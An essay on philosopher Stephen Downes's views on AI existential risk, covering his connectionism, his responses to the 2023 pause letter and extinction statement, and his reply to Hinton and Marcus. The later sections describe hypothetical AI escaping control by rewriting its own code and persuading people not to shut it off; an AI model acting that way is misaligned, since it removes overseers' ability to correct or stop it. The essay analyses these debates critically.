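# Stephen Downes on existential risk from AI

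## Stephen Downes, his newsletter and his theory of mind

Stephen Downes is a Canadian philosopher and specialist in online learning. Since 2001 he has published OLDaily, a weekday newsletter of short commentaries on items he has found on the web. In it he has discussed whether artificial intelligence endangers humanity. He accepts that neural networks understand and expects machines to become smarter than people, but he doubts they will take over and worries more about the people who hold power. His confidence in neural networks comes from a theory of mind he had begun to form by the early 1990s.

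An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. Those who fear it usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as when a group has a model help it make a pathogen. Making a system faithfully follow its user does not protect against misuse, because the user may be the one who intends the harm.

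### From philosophy to online learning

Downes earned a BA and an MA in philosophy at the University of Calgary, where he specialised in epistemology and the philosophy of science. According to *About Stephen Downes*, the biography on his website, he then completed everything but the dissertation for a doctorate at the University of Alberta. In *25 Years of OLDaily* (2026), he traced his career in educational technology to his student days, when he and two friends used multiplayer text-game software to set up an academic meeting place called The Painted Porch. He later put courses on the web for a community college in Manitoba, and in 2001 he joined the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency. He retired from the NRC on 8 April 2026.

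His best-known project there was a 2008 course he ran with George Siemens, a fellow theorist of online learning. Many in the field count it as the first massive open online course, or MOOC. It was free and open to anyone.

Downes still writes about AI in retirement. In *Survey Results*, a September 2026 blog post, he wrote that he wanted to counter both the broad scepticism about AI and the "over-emphasis on large corporate AI models". So he approaches the subject as an enthusiast for the technology who wants big companies to own less of it, although he uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to write his own software.

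### How an OLDaily post is made

Downes published the first issue of OLDaily on 15 May 2001. He counted 6,584 issues on its 25th anniversary, and the newsletter was still running at the end of November 2026. Its format has hardly changed. Downes told Stefanie Panke in the interview *If we want better AI, we have to become better people* that he gives the title, author and source of each item he links to, then adds a comment of perhaps 100 words, 200 at most. The newsletter carries the notice "100% human-authored", which he added when other newsletters began to offer AI summaries of articles, because he wanted readers to know that they were getting his own background and opinions.

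This format makes OLDaily tricky to use as evidence of what Downes thinks, because the titles are not his. A November 2026 post took its weary-sounding title, "More Wasted Words On GenAI", from the blogger Wouter Groeneveld, but Downes's comment rejects Groeneveld's argument that using a chatbot means switching off one's brain.

The comments also differ in kind, even among the few days of posts that Downes (2026) gathered in *OLWeekly*, the newsletter's weekly edition. He relayed a paper in which Jad Nohra predicts that a single AI will be able to "know" all of science by about 2030. He called the paper interesting and clearly written but did not say whether he believed the prediction. He endorsed the programmer Ben Balter's report that AI had made open-source work fun again, writing "This is my experience as well". An article on how young children revise their theories prompted him to make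 his own point about the danger of broad generalisations in education.

Reporting is the easiest of these to misread, because Downes often restates an author's case without quotation marks. He once opened a post with the psychologist Gary Marcus's doubts about deep learning, including that a one-year-old is better than a robot at climbing couches and that Siri is not much of an advance on ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s. Downes attributed the case to Marcus at the start, but most of the sentences that follow would look like Downes's own views out of context, though he has disagreed with Marcus for years over whether AI understands anything.

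Even when Downes states an opinion plainly, it may be only an aside. In the same week of November 2026, he called present AIs "still toys" compared with a brain of 86 billion neurons, and said that a paper on a language model that adjusts its own weights might one day count as a major turning point. Neither remark is a forecast, and it would be a mistake to infer one from them. Views he has repeated over many years, or set out at length in a talk, deserve more weight.

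The date at the foot of a post on Downes's website shows when the page was last updated. A post in *OLDaily* for 15 July 2021 now has a footer dated 28 August 2025, so only the dated issues, or the item he was commenting on, can show when he made a remark.

### Connectionism

One view that Downes has certainly repeated is connectionism, the view that thinking consists in patterns of connection and activation in networks of simple units. The simplest example is the perceptron, a model of a single nerve cell that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. As the University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* explains, a perceptron takes inputs that are either 0 or 1, together with a "bias" input that is always 1. Each input arrives over a connection, and each connection has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative. The unit multiplies every input by its weight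 and adds up the results. If the sum is above zero, the unit activates and puts out a 1; otherwise it puts out a 0:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights and b is the weight of the bias.

Learning means changing the weights. Suppose a unit that should activate for dogs but not cats has two inputs, "barks" and "has fur", plus a bias that is always on. It starts with a weight of 1 on fur and 0 on barking and the bias. When it is shown a cat, the sum is 1, so it wrongly activates. The correction subtracts 1 from the weight of each input that was on, which lowers fur to 0 and the bias to −1. When it is then shown a dog, the sum is −1 and it wrongly fails to activate, so the correction adds 1 to the weights of barking, fur and the bias. If cats and dogs keep alternating, the weights settle after five corrections at 2 for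 barking, 0 for fur and −1 for the bias. A dog now gives 2 − 1 = 1 and a cat gives −1, so the unit gets both right. It has come to ignore fur and rely on barking without anyone telling it to.

A programmer working in the rule-based tradition would have written "if it barks, it is a dog" into the program. Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist who did much to develop neural networks, drew the same contrast in his slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*. One camp, inspired by logic, took intelligence to be mainly a matter of applying rules to strings of symbols, while the other, inspired by biology, took it to be mainly a matter of learning how strong each connection in a network should be. Hinton also described how symbolic AI displaced the neural networks of the 1960s, which had only one layer of features. Back-propagation, which came in the 1980s,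 let networks have several layers and learn their own features. It works backwards from an error at the output, estimates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight a little. Today's language models acquire their billions of weights in broadly this way.

### Connectivism

Connectionism began as a theory about brains and computers. Connectivism, which Siemens and Downes developed, applies it to education, treating learning as the forming of connections in networks. In a talk to a Mexican audience, Downes (2025) insisted that knowledge is literally spread across a network of connections. In his view, to know something is to have a certain pattern of connections among one's neurons. No single neuron holds the concept of a tree, and the neurons involved in "tree" are also involved in "dog". He defines two things as connected when a change of state in one can result in a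 change of state in the other, which is a stronger condition than being associated in someone's mind or in a table of data.

Downes therefore holds that to know is to recognise. A person can pick out their mother among a hundred people at a bus station without applying a rule or a description, because seeing her activates a pattern built by years of experience. A stranger lacks that pattern and sees only a crowd. He made the same point with a game in which the audience had to finish a phrase. When the phrase was "Wayne …", several people said "Bruce", thinking of Batman, whereas Canadians would say "Gretzky", after the hockey player. Downes told them that this was "exactly what a large language model does".

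That goes too far as a description of the software, which weighs long stretches of text at once. Earlier in the same talk, Downes had acknowledged that people and computers do not learn in exactly the same way. Recognition is also the kind of case that best suits his theory. Someone who thinks the mind follows rules could point instead to long division, where people do seem to follow a procedure step by step, and the bus station example does little to answer that objection.

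Downes extends the theory to communities. He holds that any network can learn, and that a community does so by forming connections among people, much as a brain does among neurons. He and Siemens designed the MOOC on that basis, with autonomy, openness, diversity and interactivity as its principles. He has also applied the theory to AI policy, arguing that AI learns from people and not from principles.

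### "Rocks can think"

Downes's slogan that "rocks can think" means that if thinking is a matter of organisation, the material should not matter. By rocks he presumably means silicon, which is used to make computer chips. He told Panke that rocks can think if they are organised in the right way and perform physical activities in the right way. In his view, simple mechanisms, multiplied enough times, produce thought and experience. He apologised for "a bad answer to a good question", then added that the same thing can be seen in flocks of starlings and in metronomes that tick on a shared board.

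In March 2026 Downes discussed a paper's claim that a machine could be conscious only because of its physical make-up, never because of the structure of its program. He asked why, in that case, human neural networks are conscious while rocks are not. His own view was that consciousness arises in physical systems "if they are organized in certain ways". His reply consisted of a question and a counter-assertion, and he said himself that someone still needed to take the time to refute the paper properly.

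His answer to the linguist Emily M. Bender has a similar gap. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Downes objected that such arguments beg the question, since human cognition may itself take place in a neural net. The objection is fair, but it can also be made against Downes, because Bender's side would want him to show that human understanding is nothing more than the activity of a network.

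The slogan also conflates two claims, one about thinking and one about consciousness. Only the claim about thinking matters much to AI takeover, because a machine could plan against people whether or not it felt anything. Downes is firm on that claim. Writing about his contribution to an Elon University report, he described a "second Copernican revolution", in which people come to terms with not being at the centre of the thinking world. When another writer called the same discovery a Copernican trauma, Downes objected only to the word "trauma", saying it was properly a revolution. One word is slight evidence of his temperament, but he does not seem inclined to dread.

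### Following Hinton's research

Downes followed Hinton's research for many years before Hinton became known for warning about AI. On 26 November 2012 he linked to a critical article by Marcus in *The New Yorker* about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Downes (2012) told *OLDaily* readers that the article "isn't exactly fair to Hinton's approach" and pointed them to a lecture by Hinton. In a later post on back-propagation, Downes recalled that the work of the 1980s "got me very excited at the time" and added that he was trying to build a network of connected learners, with people. After Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, gave their joint Turing Lecture in 2019, Downes wrote "Great stuff" and highlighted their hope of explaining reasoning without inferences and rules.

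By mid-2021 he had also written about GLOM, Hinton's idea for how a network might represent the parts of a whole. Such a network encodes its input as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and finds "islands of agreement" where those vectors resemble one another. Downes said he liked the idea because he had the same intuition in 1993, but he added that an intuition is very different from a worked-out idea and that he claimed no discovery. That July he recommended a history of neural networks by Andrey Kurenkov and called the work it describes "obviously influential" on his own thinking, and on connectivism in particular. Downes therefore already shared much of Hinton's picture of how minds work when he came to judge Hinton's warnings.

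On 8 October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. Downes (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*, explained the award in a few sentences and reminded readers of his own enthusiasm for the approach, "despite the scepticism of cognitive theorists". He did not mention Hinton's warnings, although AP's *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) mentioned "new threats to humanity" in its first sentence. Little can be inferred from the omission, because the post is very short and Downes discussed the warnings on other occasions.

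The education writer Donald Clark had called Hinton a learning theorist. In *Learning theorist gets Nobel Prize* (2024), Downes welcomed the label because he thought the learning theories used in education were too vague to build anything with. As an example, he asked what "making meaning" is. He also repeated Clark's point that AI is not all pure neural networks. In his talk the following May, he was less careful and told his audience that all the AI in the news was based on connectionism.

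## His replies to the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, two public appeals brought the fear of AI catastrophe to a wide audience, and Downes answered each with one paragraph in OLDaily. The first was the pause letter, which came out two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, sponsored it. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reported that they wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

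The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that during the pause labs could continue other research and keep selling the systems they had already released. It proposed using the amount of computation in a training run to approximate a system's power, so that the pause might apply above some threshold. The labs would use the time to agree on shared safety protocols, though the institute expected wider governance work to take much longer than six months.

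More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the night of 28 March, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the philosophers Seth Lazar and Huw Price. The Decoder also listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, Downes's old opponent on deep learning. Some of the early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

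### Who wanted a pause, and why

While the letter was circulating, Downes described the institute as "a collection of some MIT professors, some actors, and Elon Musk", which he would not call a common front for oversight and regulation. He doubted that ethics was the main driver and thought fear of being left behind by Microsoft and Google was more likely. He then cited Donald Clark, who held that such a moral panic is typical of every major shift in technology and that huge teams were already working on regulation in dozens of countries. Downes plainly approved of both points, and added that people had been thinking about the ethics of AI all along. He did not say whether a pause would be a good idea.

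His complaint about the sponsors has some merit. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute, and reported that four AI experts had expressed concern that the letter cited their work. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations, and most signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign, so it was hardly the joint work of a whole field. But Downes was describing the institute, and the signatories were a much more mixed group. They included both Bengio and Marcus, who are on opposite sides of a long dispute over what deep learning can do.

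The inference from who the sponsors were to what motivated them is weaker. Rivalry may well explain Musk's support, since he announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. It is a poor explanation for Bengio and Russell, who both worked at universities, and a worse one for the three researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, who signed even though a pause would have delayed their own employer. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records the reasons Bengio gave at a press conference. He was concerned that powerful tools can have negative uses and that society was not ready to deal with them. He wanted better guardrails, audits of the largest models and international talks like those countries had held on nuclear weapons. His worry was at least partly about misuse, which Downes also takes seriously.

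It is also hard to tell from a signature whether the signer was motivated by rivalry. The letter criticized the labs for being in an "out-of-control race". Someone losing a race has a reason to ask for a halt, and so does a bystander who thinks racing makes everyone careless.

Even if Downes guessed the motive correctly, the proposal could still have been right. Its merits depended on how dangerous the next models would be, whether anyone could verify a halt and what the labs would do with the time, and Downes addressed none of this. Motives matter more for deciding whom to trust to write the rules. If his point was roughly that a body funded by Musk should not lead on oversight, as his phrase about a "common front" suggests, the post is more reasonable than it first looks.

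Clark's point about existing regulation is true, but it does not answer the institute's complaint, which was that such work was not enough. The institute knew about the work and had supported some of it, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The signatories opened the letter, which Stein-Perlman (2023) reposted on a discussion forum in *FLI open letter*, by arguing that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that "this level of planning and management is not happening". To answer them, Clark or Downes would have had to show that the regulators' work, however many teams and countries were involved, was adequate to a change of that size or would at least arrive in time, and the AI Act was still a draft.

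### The moral-panic argument

Downes quoted only Clark's premise, "Every major shift in technology gets this reaction". Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. Every major new technology sets off alarm.
2. The alarm usually turns out to be excessive.
3. AI is a major new technology and has set off alarm.
4. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably excessive.

The first premise cannot carry the conclusion by itself. If people raise the alarm over dangerous and harmless technologies alike, then the alarm carries no information either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

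odds of danger after the alarm = odds before it × P(alarm | dangerous) ÷ P(alarm | harmless).

If people are certain to be alarmed whether or not AI is seriously dangerous, their alarm doesn't change the odds that it is. Someone who had put the chance of serious danger at one in ten should still put it at one in ten. Taken literally, Clark's premise is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must be dangerous because so many people fear it, but it gives no reason to think AI is safe.

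The argument therefore depends on its second premise, which in turn depends on which cases are counted. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also spoke of a "moral panic" and compared it to past fears about video games and the bicycle. Counting cases like these makes the rate of real danger low, while including nuclear weapons would raise it. Some cases are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute's own precedent for a pause was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists halted experiments with it and met at Asilomar in 1975 to prohibit some kinds of experiment and write rules for others. If no disaster followed, that may be because the fear was excessive or because the rules worked.

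Even a well-chosen base rate is only a starting point for an estimate, which should then change with evidence about the particular case. The worries about bicycles did not involve machines that might form plans. Downes believes that neural networks can think, so the comparison with earlier inventions is weaker for him than for someone who regards AI as an elaborate tool.

Clegg was arguing against premature regulation on behalf of Meta, which regulation would have constrained. If Musk's interests are a reason to doubt the pause letter, Meta's should also be a reason to doubt the charge of panic.

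About five weeks after the letter appeared, Downes explained his own diagnosis more fully. Writing in OLDaily (2023) about "TruthGPT Coin", a cryptocurrency scam that borrowed the vocabulary of AI, he blamed "the hucksters and promoters trying to make a quick buck" and found nothing inherently wrong with the technology. In the same issue he attributed the unhealthy habits of debate about AI in education to the community. His reply to the pause letter had likewise focused on the people around the technology. That focus is sensible for a scam, but AI takeover would involve a system doing harm that its makers and users had not intended, and blaming hucksters does not address that possibility.

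### The extinction statement

The second appeal, published on 30 May 2023, was one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton's name came first. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by Microsoft's chief technology officer. Downes did not repeat the charge that signatories feared being left behind by Microsoft and Google. That fear could not explain a statement signed by leaders of both companies' AI work.

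Downes quoted the extinction statement in full and offered "two thoughts". The first was that the whole world ought to be working to prevent extinction "by anything", not only by AI. "Have we learned nothing from Oumuamua?" he asked. Astronomers detected ʻOumuamua, the first known object from another star system to pass through ours, in 2017, when it was already on its way out. Downes did not explain the reference. He presumably meant that something could strike the Earth with little warning, though he may have been joking about the speculation that ʻOumuamua was an alien craft.

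Read literally, Downes's first thought commits him to more than the statement does. If preventing extinction from any cause should be a priority, then preventing extinction from AI should be one, provided there is some real chance of it. But setting priorities means ranking risks, and Downes's "anything" doesn't rank them. The statement was contentious because it placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Accepting or rejecting that placement requires some idea of how likely extinction from AI is, which Downes didn't give.

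His second thought was that "the ongoing risk of extinction from global climate change" was missing. This is an odd objection, because the statement introduced its examples with "such as", which leaves room for others. People who work on the climate did not take the omission as a slight either. The signatories included Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, and Alan Robock, a professor of climate science at Rutgers University. Still, the drafters did choose two other examples. But Downes also assumed that climate change threatens extinction and not only catastrophe, and his comparison depended on that stronger claim.

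Downes ended by guessing that the drafters knew that even an extinction-level event "won't capture the public imagination without the right publicity". Publicity was their declared purpose. They explained in the preamble that they wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts shared the concern. That purpose has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

### Present harms

Many critics of the statement called extinction talk a distraction from harm that AI was already doing. Downes fits badly among them, despite his remark about climate change, as a comparison with a better-developed reply shows. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to do any harm that a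 rogue AI might do, and to do it much sooner. They also thought the industry leaders who had signed were well placed to use AI to gather power and wealth, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would entrench them further.

Their main argument is a dilemma for the signatories. If they believe that present systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and the researchers should call for eliminating the systems. If they believe instead that runaway AI requires some unforeseeable scientific advance, inequality and threats to freedom should come first, because people can act on those now.

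This leaves out anyone who thinks the danger is some years off and that preparing for it will take as long. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, took roughly that view. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he observed that pandemics had not been a public concern before COVID-19, and he urged governments to set up institutions early while also dealing with misuse and misinformation. The Future of Life Institute had likewise said that its concern for the future did not exclude concern about discrimination or lost work. Neither side offered evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from such problems. Lazar and his co-authors wanted to keep extreme risks in the conversation but stop them dominating it. Lazar had signed the pause letter two months before, so a person could doubt the extinction statement and still support a pause.

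Downes shares their suspicion of the people who control the technology, and he later found merit in the argument that the danger is powerful people using AI to exploit others rather than AI taking over. Like them, he noticed the absence of climate change. But they wanted the world to put AI's present harms first, and neither of his two posts mentions a present harm from AI. He raised climate change as a rival cause of extinction and did not suggest that AI was making it worse.

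### His criticism of AI's critics

In later posts Downes moved further from the critics who stress present harms. Commenting on another piece by Clark, he said he was puzzled by "the rage against AI", which seemed to him out of proportion to AI's impact. He wrote that critics exaggerate the environmental impact, the social harm and the extent of corporate oligopoly. He asked why but did not offer an answer.

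He was sharper about an article by Sonya McChristie, who had called AI a bubble that was deepening inequality and worsening the climate crisis. In *Trying to Predict the Future of AI*, Downes complained that writers make such claims "without any real evidence" and that single instances do not show a trend. He added that educators do themselves no favours when they scatter before AI "squawking like frightened chickens". The demand for evidence is fair, but his reply did not meet it. He asserted, without a figure or source, that smart energy management has already saved more energy than AI will probably ever consume. Yet when another article warned of job losses, Downes wrote that AI "obviously" brings the possibility of even greater economic inequality. He seems to object to how sweeping the critics' claims are and how confidently they make them.

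He also objects to critics who underestimate the technology. In April 2025 the writer Jasmine Sun complained that many of the strongest thinkers about society still regarded language models as "buggy auto-complete". Downes (2025), in *AGI (disambiguation)*, replied "It's not that, of course", and said that her essay captured some of his frustrations with people who write critically about education. Most of the post quotes Sun. She argued that critics no longer try to anticipate what AI may do because they have become so afraid of "critihype", criticism that repeats the sellers' inflated claims by taking them seriously. She insisted that anticipating what AI may do requires some speculation.

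By agreeing with Sun, Downes has given up the quickest way to dismiss AI takeover, which is to say that auto-complete cannot take over anything. Her advice would also apply to his own 2023 posts, in which he speculated about the motives and publicity of the people who warned of catastrophe but hardly at all about the catastrophe itself.

### Later open letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched another appeal, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who ranged from Hinton and Bengio to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Downes did not comment on the appeal in OLDaily on 22 October, the day it appeared, or on 23 October. He links to only six to eight items a day, so the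 omission is not evidence of what he thought.

On the day of the launch, Downes was "inclined to agree" with the technologist Anil Dash, who had written that AI is "a normal technology like any other". For that reason he recommended a paper on the economics of AI agents, which he found free of both unreasonable hype and "apocalyptic fears". He expected many versions of AI to pursue different agendas, interacting and sometimes competing, with no single AI running everything. Eight days later, in OLDaily for 30 October, he presented a talk that classified uses of AI by their benefits, and described it as an alternative to "risk-based or fear-based analyses" of AI ethics.

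The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came from employees of AI companies. In the passage reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they argued that humanity may need to pace the development of AI and that companies and governments should prepare to cooperate before it is too late. OpenAI backed the effort. Downes did not discuss the letter in the 29 July or 31 July 2026 issues of OLDaily.

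In the second of those issues, however, he introduced an article on AI and learning by saying that people predict either doom or utopia, and that the future is "(of course) somewhere in the middle". That may prove right, but a prediction is not more likely to be true just because it lies between two extremes. The remark also doesn't address most of what the 2023 signatories said. They warned of a risk, and someone who thinks a good outcome is likely can still want to reduce the chance of a terrible one.

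## His replies to Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus

In 2023 Downes replied point by point to Hinton's warnings in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, a blog post laid out as a panel discussion. On 8 October that year the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in which Hinton told the reporter Scott Pelley that AI might take over from humanity. Gary Marcus published the transcript with his own replies inserted, as though he had been in the studio. Downes told OLDaily readers that this was a neat idea and that he was stealing it. His post is undated, but it treats the American road-death count for 2022 as last year's, which dates it to 2023.

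Hinton was speaking only to Pelley, Marcus responded to a transcript, and Downes replied to both afterwards, so this was not a live debate. Marcus joked that Hinton did not seem to hear his questions. Downes often explains what Hinton must have meant, but these explanations are his own interpretations.

Downes's version also omits what Hinton wanted done about the danger. In the narration of CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Pelley said Hinton wanted experiments to understand AI better, government regulation, and a world treaty banning military robots. Without that passage, Hinton appears to see a danger and propose nothing. Downes never says what he thinks of the proposals.

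Hinton had left Google that May to speak about the dangers, as CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* reported. Downes does not appear to have commented on the departure in OLDaily, so the panel post is the best evidence of how he took Hinton's warnings that year.

### Mistakes and understanding

Hinton told Pelley that AI systems understand, are intelligent, and have experiences "in the same sense as people do". Marcus objected that he would not credit such systems with understanding in any deep sense, and he listed their blunders. A chatbot had invented a 220–215 vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Models that had learned that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son could not work out that she is his mother, although Hinton had written a classic paper almost forty years earlier on getting networks to infer family relationships.

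Downes replied that mistakes make AI more like people, and gave the example that he used to think the lines on the road were for motorcycles. Hinton has defended the networks in much the same way. Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, quotes him as saying that such confabulations are "exactly what people do". Downes also said that his cat understands a lot of things but does not reason, or at least not very well. The old rule-based programs got their facts right and reasoned correctly, yet nobody said that they understood anything, so he concluded that Hinton must mean something else by "understand".

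Downes is right that a mistake doesn't disprove intelligence, but the kind of mistake matters. He pointed out that Garry Kasparov must have made mistakes at chess and nobody stopped calling him intelligent. But Kasparov's mistakes were those of a strong player in a hard position. A player who could not remember how the knight moves would raise a different doubt, and the example of Cruise and his mother is closer to that. Downes half concedes this elsewhere in the post, where he says AI makes mistakes "no human would ever make" and takes them as a sign of originality. It is hard to use AI's errors to show both that it resembles people and that it does more than copy them. Still, Marcus was describing the models of 2023, and his list is now a poor guide to what AI can do.

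On experience, Marcus asked whether Hinton really thought that language models feel pain or joy. Downes answered that "in the same sense" means "in the same way", and doesn't mean that machines have the same sensations and emotions. He said that a fly has experiences in the same way as a human, through activations and patterns in a neural network, but he doubted that anyone would call a fly conscious. Hinton had also said that present systems probably aren't conscious, and Marcus thought this was a contradiction. Downes's reading resolves it by giving "experience" a much weaker meaning than most viewers of the programme would have supposed.

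The three men then argued about prediction. Language models produce text by predicting the next word, and Hinton argued that doing this very accurately requires understanding the sentence. To demonstrate this to Pelley, he gave GPT-4 a riddle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow, where yellow paint fades to white within a year and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones, since painting those would waste resources. Marcus complained that the programme showed only a success. He also argued that software with a big enough database could predict words fairly well by looking up the most similar sentence.

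Downes answered that transformers, the kind of network behind GPT, don't work by looking sentences up. As evidence, he said that anti-plagiarism software finds only some of GPT's word sequences in existing text. That is a good reply to the charge of copying, but new sentences can still be nonsense, so it doesn't show that GPT understands what it writes. The riddle is better evidence, because the answer depends on keeping track of what happens to the paint. Marcus said that having a large database of Ancient Greek would not mean he understood Greek, and Downes replied that it would not mean he didn't. Neither man could get further without saying what understanding is. Downes had asked for that discussion early in the post, but the closest he came to a definition was saying that intelligence is processing information "in the right way".

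### Surpassing people

When Pelley asked whether people would become the second most intelligent beings on the planet, Hinton said yes. Downes replied that people already live with machines that are stronger and faster than they are and that can fly, and he did not see why more intelligent machines should be more shocking. The comparison overlooks that people control those machines by being more intelligent than they are. A crane can lift more than any person, but a person decides what it lifts. A machine that surpassed people at planning and persuasion would surpass them at the skills they use to control other machines.

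He ended the post by arguing that if machines "reason along much the same lines humans do", their speed and scale mean that "they will eventually surpass us". He gave no date for this, though he had said earlier that machine consciousness, a separate matter, might take a while because human consciousness took millions of years.

Hinton reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. He told Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, but that the chatbot knew far more. He inferred that the chatbot had a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. Marcus thought the comparison was a mistake because the brain has more than a thousand types of neuron and chatbots have nothing like that variety. Downes accepted that the brain's neurons are more varied but insisted that artificial and human neurons are the same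 sort of thing.

The difference between the two routes matters for safety. On Downes's account, AI is a mind like ours but faster and with more capacity, so a teacher's experience with people should be some guide to it. Hinton thinks AI may learn in a better way than we do, and that nobody knows in detail what goes on inside it. Researchers designed the learning algorithm, he said, and the algorithm produced the network from data, somewhat as evolution produces animals. Downes answered that human learners are also unpredictable, and that we deal with this by testing them repeatedly and giving them a lot of feedback. But tests are more reliable for finding out what students can do than for predicting what they will do when they aren't being tested.

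### Code, authority and persuasion

Pelley asked about systems that write and run their own code. Hinton called this a serious worry, because a system might escape control by modifying itself. Marcus agreed and added that it might also escape control because it didn't know what it was doing. Downes's reply was his most worried in the exchange: "Our big problem is that we won't know which of the two they're doing." He did not elaborate, but if people cannot distinguish a clever evasion from a blunder, they will not know whether to fix a bug or shut the system down.

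When Marcus said that people were giving too much authority to machines they could not control, Downes replied, "I don't think we've given machines any authority just yet." His own later remarks on medicine suggest otherwise. He predicted that a doctor would soon need a very good reason to disagree with an AI's diagnosis, and he could easily imagine a doctor following intuition instead and losing the malpractice case. He also quoted an account of software that reviews brain images and alerts the stroke specialist, sometimes before the radiologist knows that the scan has happened. People in these cases defer to the machine because it is usually right, and after a while they are worse off if they don't. This gives the machine a kind of authority without any law putting it in charge, and that is probably the kind that matters most here.

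Marcus also said he worried about letting poorly understood networks write code at all. Downes asked, "As opposed to humans, or as opposed to perfection?" This is the right question about ordinary bugs, since human programmers make plenty of them. But it doesn't address Hinton's worry about a program that rewrites itself, because no human programmer can rewrite his own brain.

Hinton thought that an AI system that became malevolent would talk people out of turning it off, having learned from every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli. Downes replied that people can influence AI too, and he expected that training and educating AIs, or "manipulating" them, would become the really significant function of humans. He has since developed this into a view that AI learns by example and not from rules.

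The idea is attractive, and it is the nearest thing in the post to a plan for safety. But Downes was describing what people can do while a system is learning, whereas Hinton was describing what happens if that has gone wrong and someone tries to switch the system off. Teaching a system well makes that situation less likely, but no easier to get out of. The influence may also become unequal, because Downes expects AI to outgrow its human teachers.

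### The risk of standing still

Hinton said he could see no path that guaranteed safety, and Marcus added that rushing ahead creates risk. Downes replied that "standing pat" creates risk as well. He wrote that nothing is risk-free, and that the questions are what the risks are, who takes them, and "why it always has to be the poor and the powerless".

This is a better objection to caution than anything in his posts on the pause letter and the extinction statement, because delay does harm people. If AI finds a drug two years sooner, some people live who would otherwise have died, and Hinton himself expected AI to do great good in medicine. But Downes did not say how going ahead would shift the risk away from the poor. They have no more say over what an AI company trains than over whether a government stops it. An AI takeover would harm them along with everyone else, and they would have benefited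 less from AI beforehand.

Comparing the two risks also means asking which losses people could recover from. Hinton argued that people usually get a totally new thing wrong the first time, and that "we can't afford to get it wrong with these things". Downes partly disagreed, saying that it hardly matters if ChatGPT gets the name of the Speaker wrong, but it does matter if it starts a nuclear war. The distinction is sensible, but in drawing it Downes concedes Hinton's point, since Hinton was talking about AI takeover and not small factual errors.

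In his first remark on the panel, Downes said that not knowing what we are doing is normal, and that the real question is whether we can adapt. People adapt by making a mistake, surviving it and changing what they do. That might well work for factual errors, bad diagnoses and even some large accidents, but it would not work for an AI takeover, in which people would lose the power to change what happens next.

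### Takeover and bad actors

Pelley asked Hinton why people had to get it right. Hinton answered that the machines might take over, and that it was not clear anyone could stop them "ever wanting to". He was not saying that it would happen. Marcus was much more worried about bad actors deliberately misusing AI, but agreed that nobody could fully rule out a takeover.

Downes wrote of an AI takeover, "I don't think it will happen either." Like Marcus, he worried more about bad actors, by which he meant fallible human beings who make mistakes and work with bad data. He added that science-fiction writers have wrestled with the possibility of a takeover since the invention of AI, "along with dozens more apocalyptic futures for humanity".

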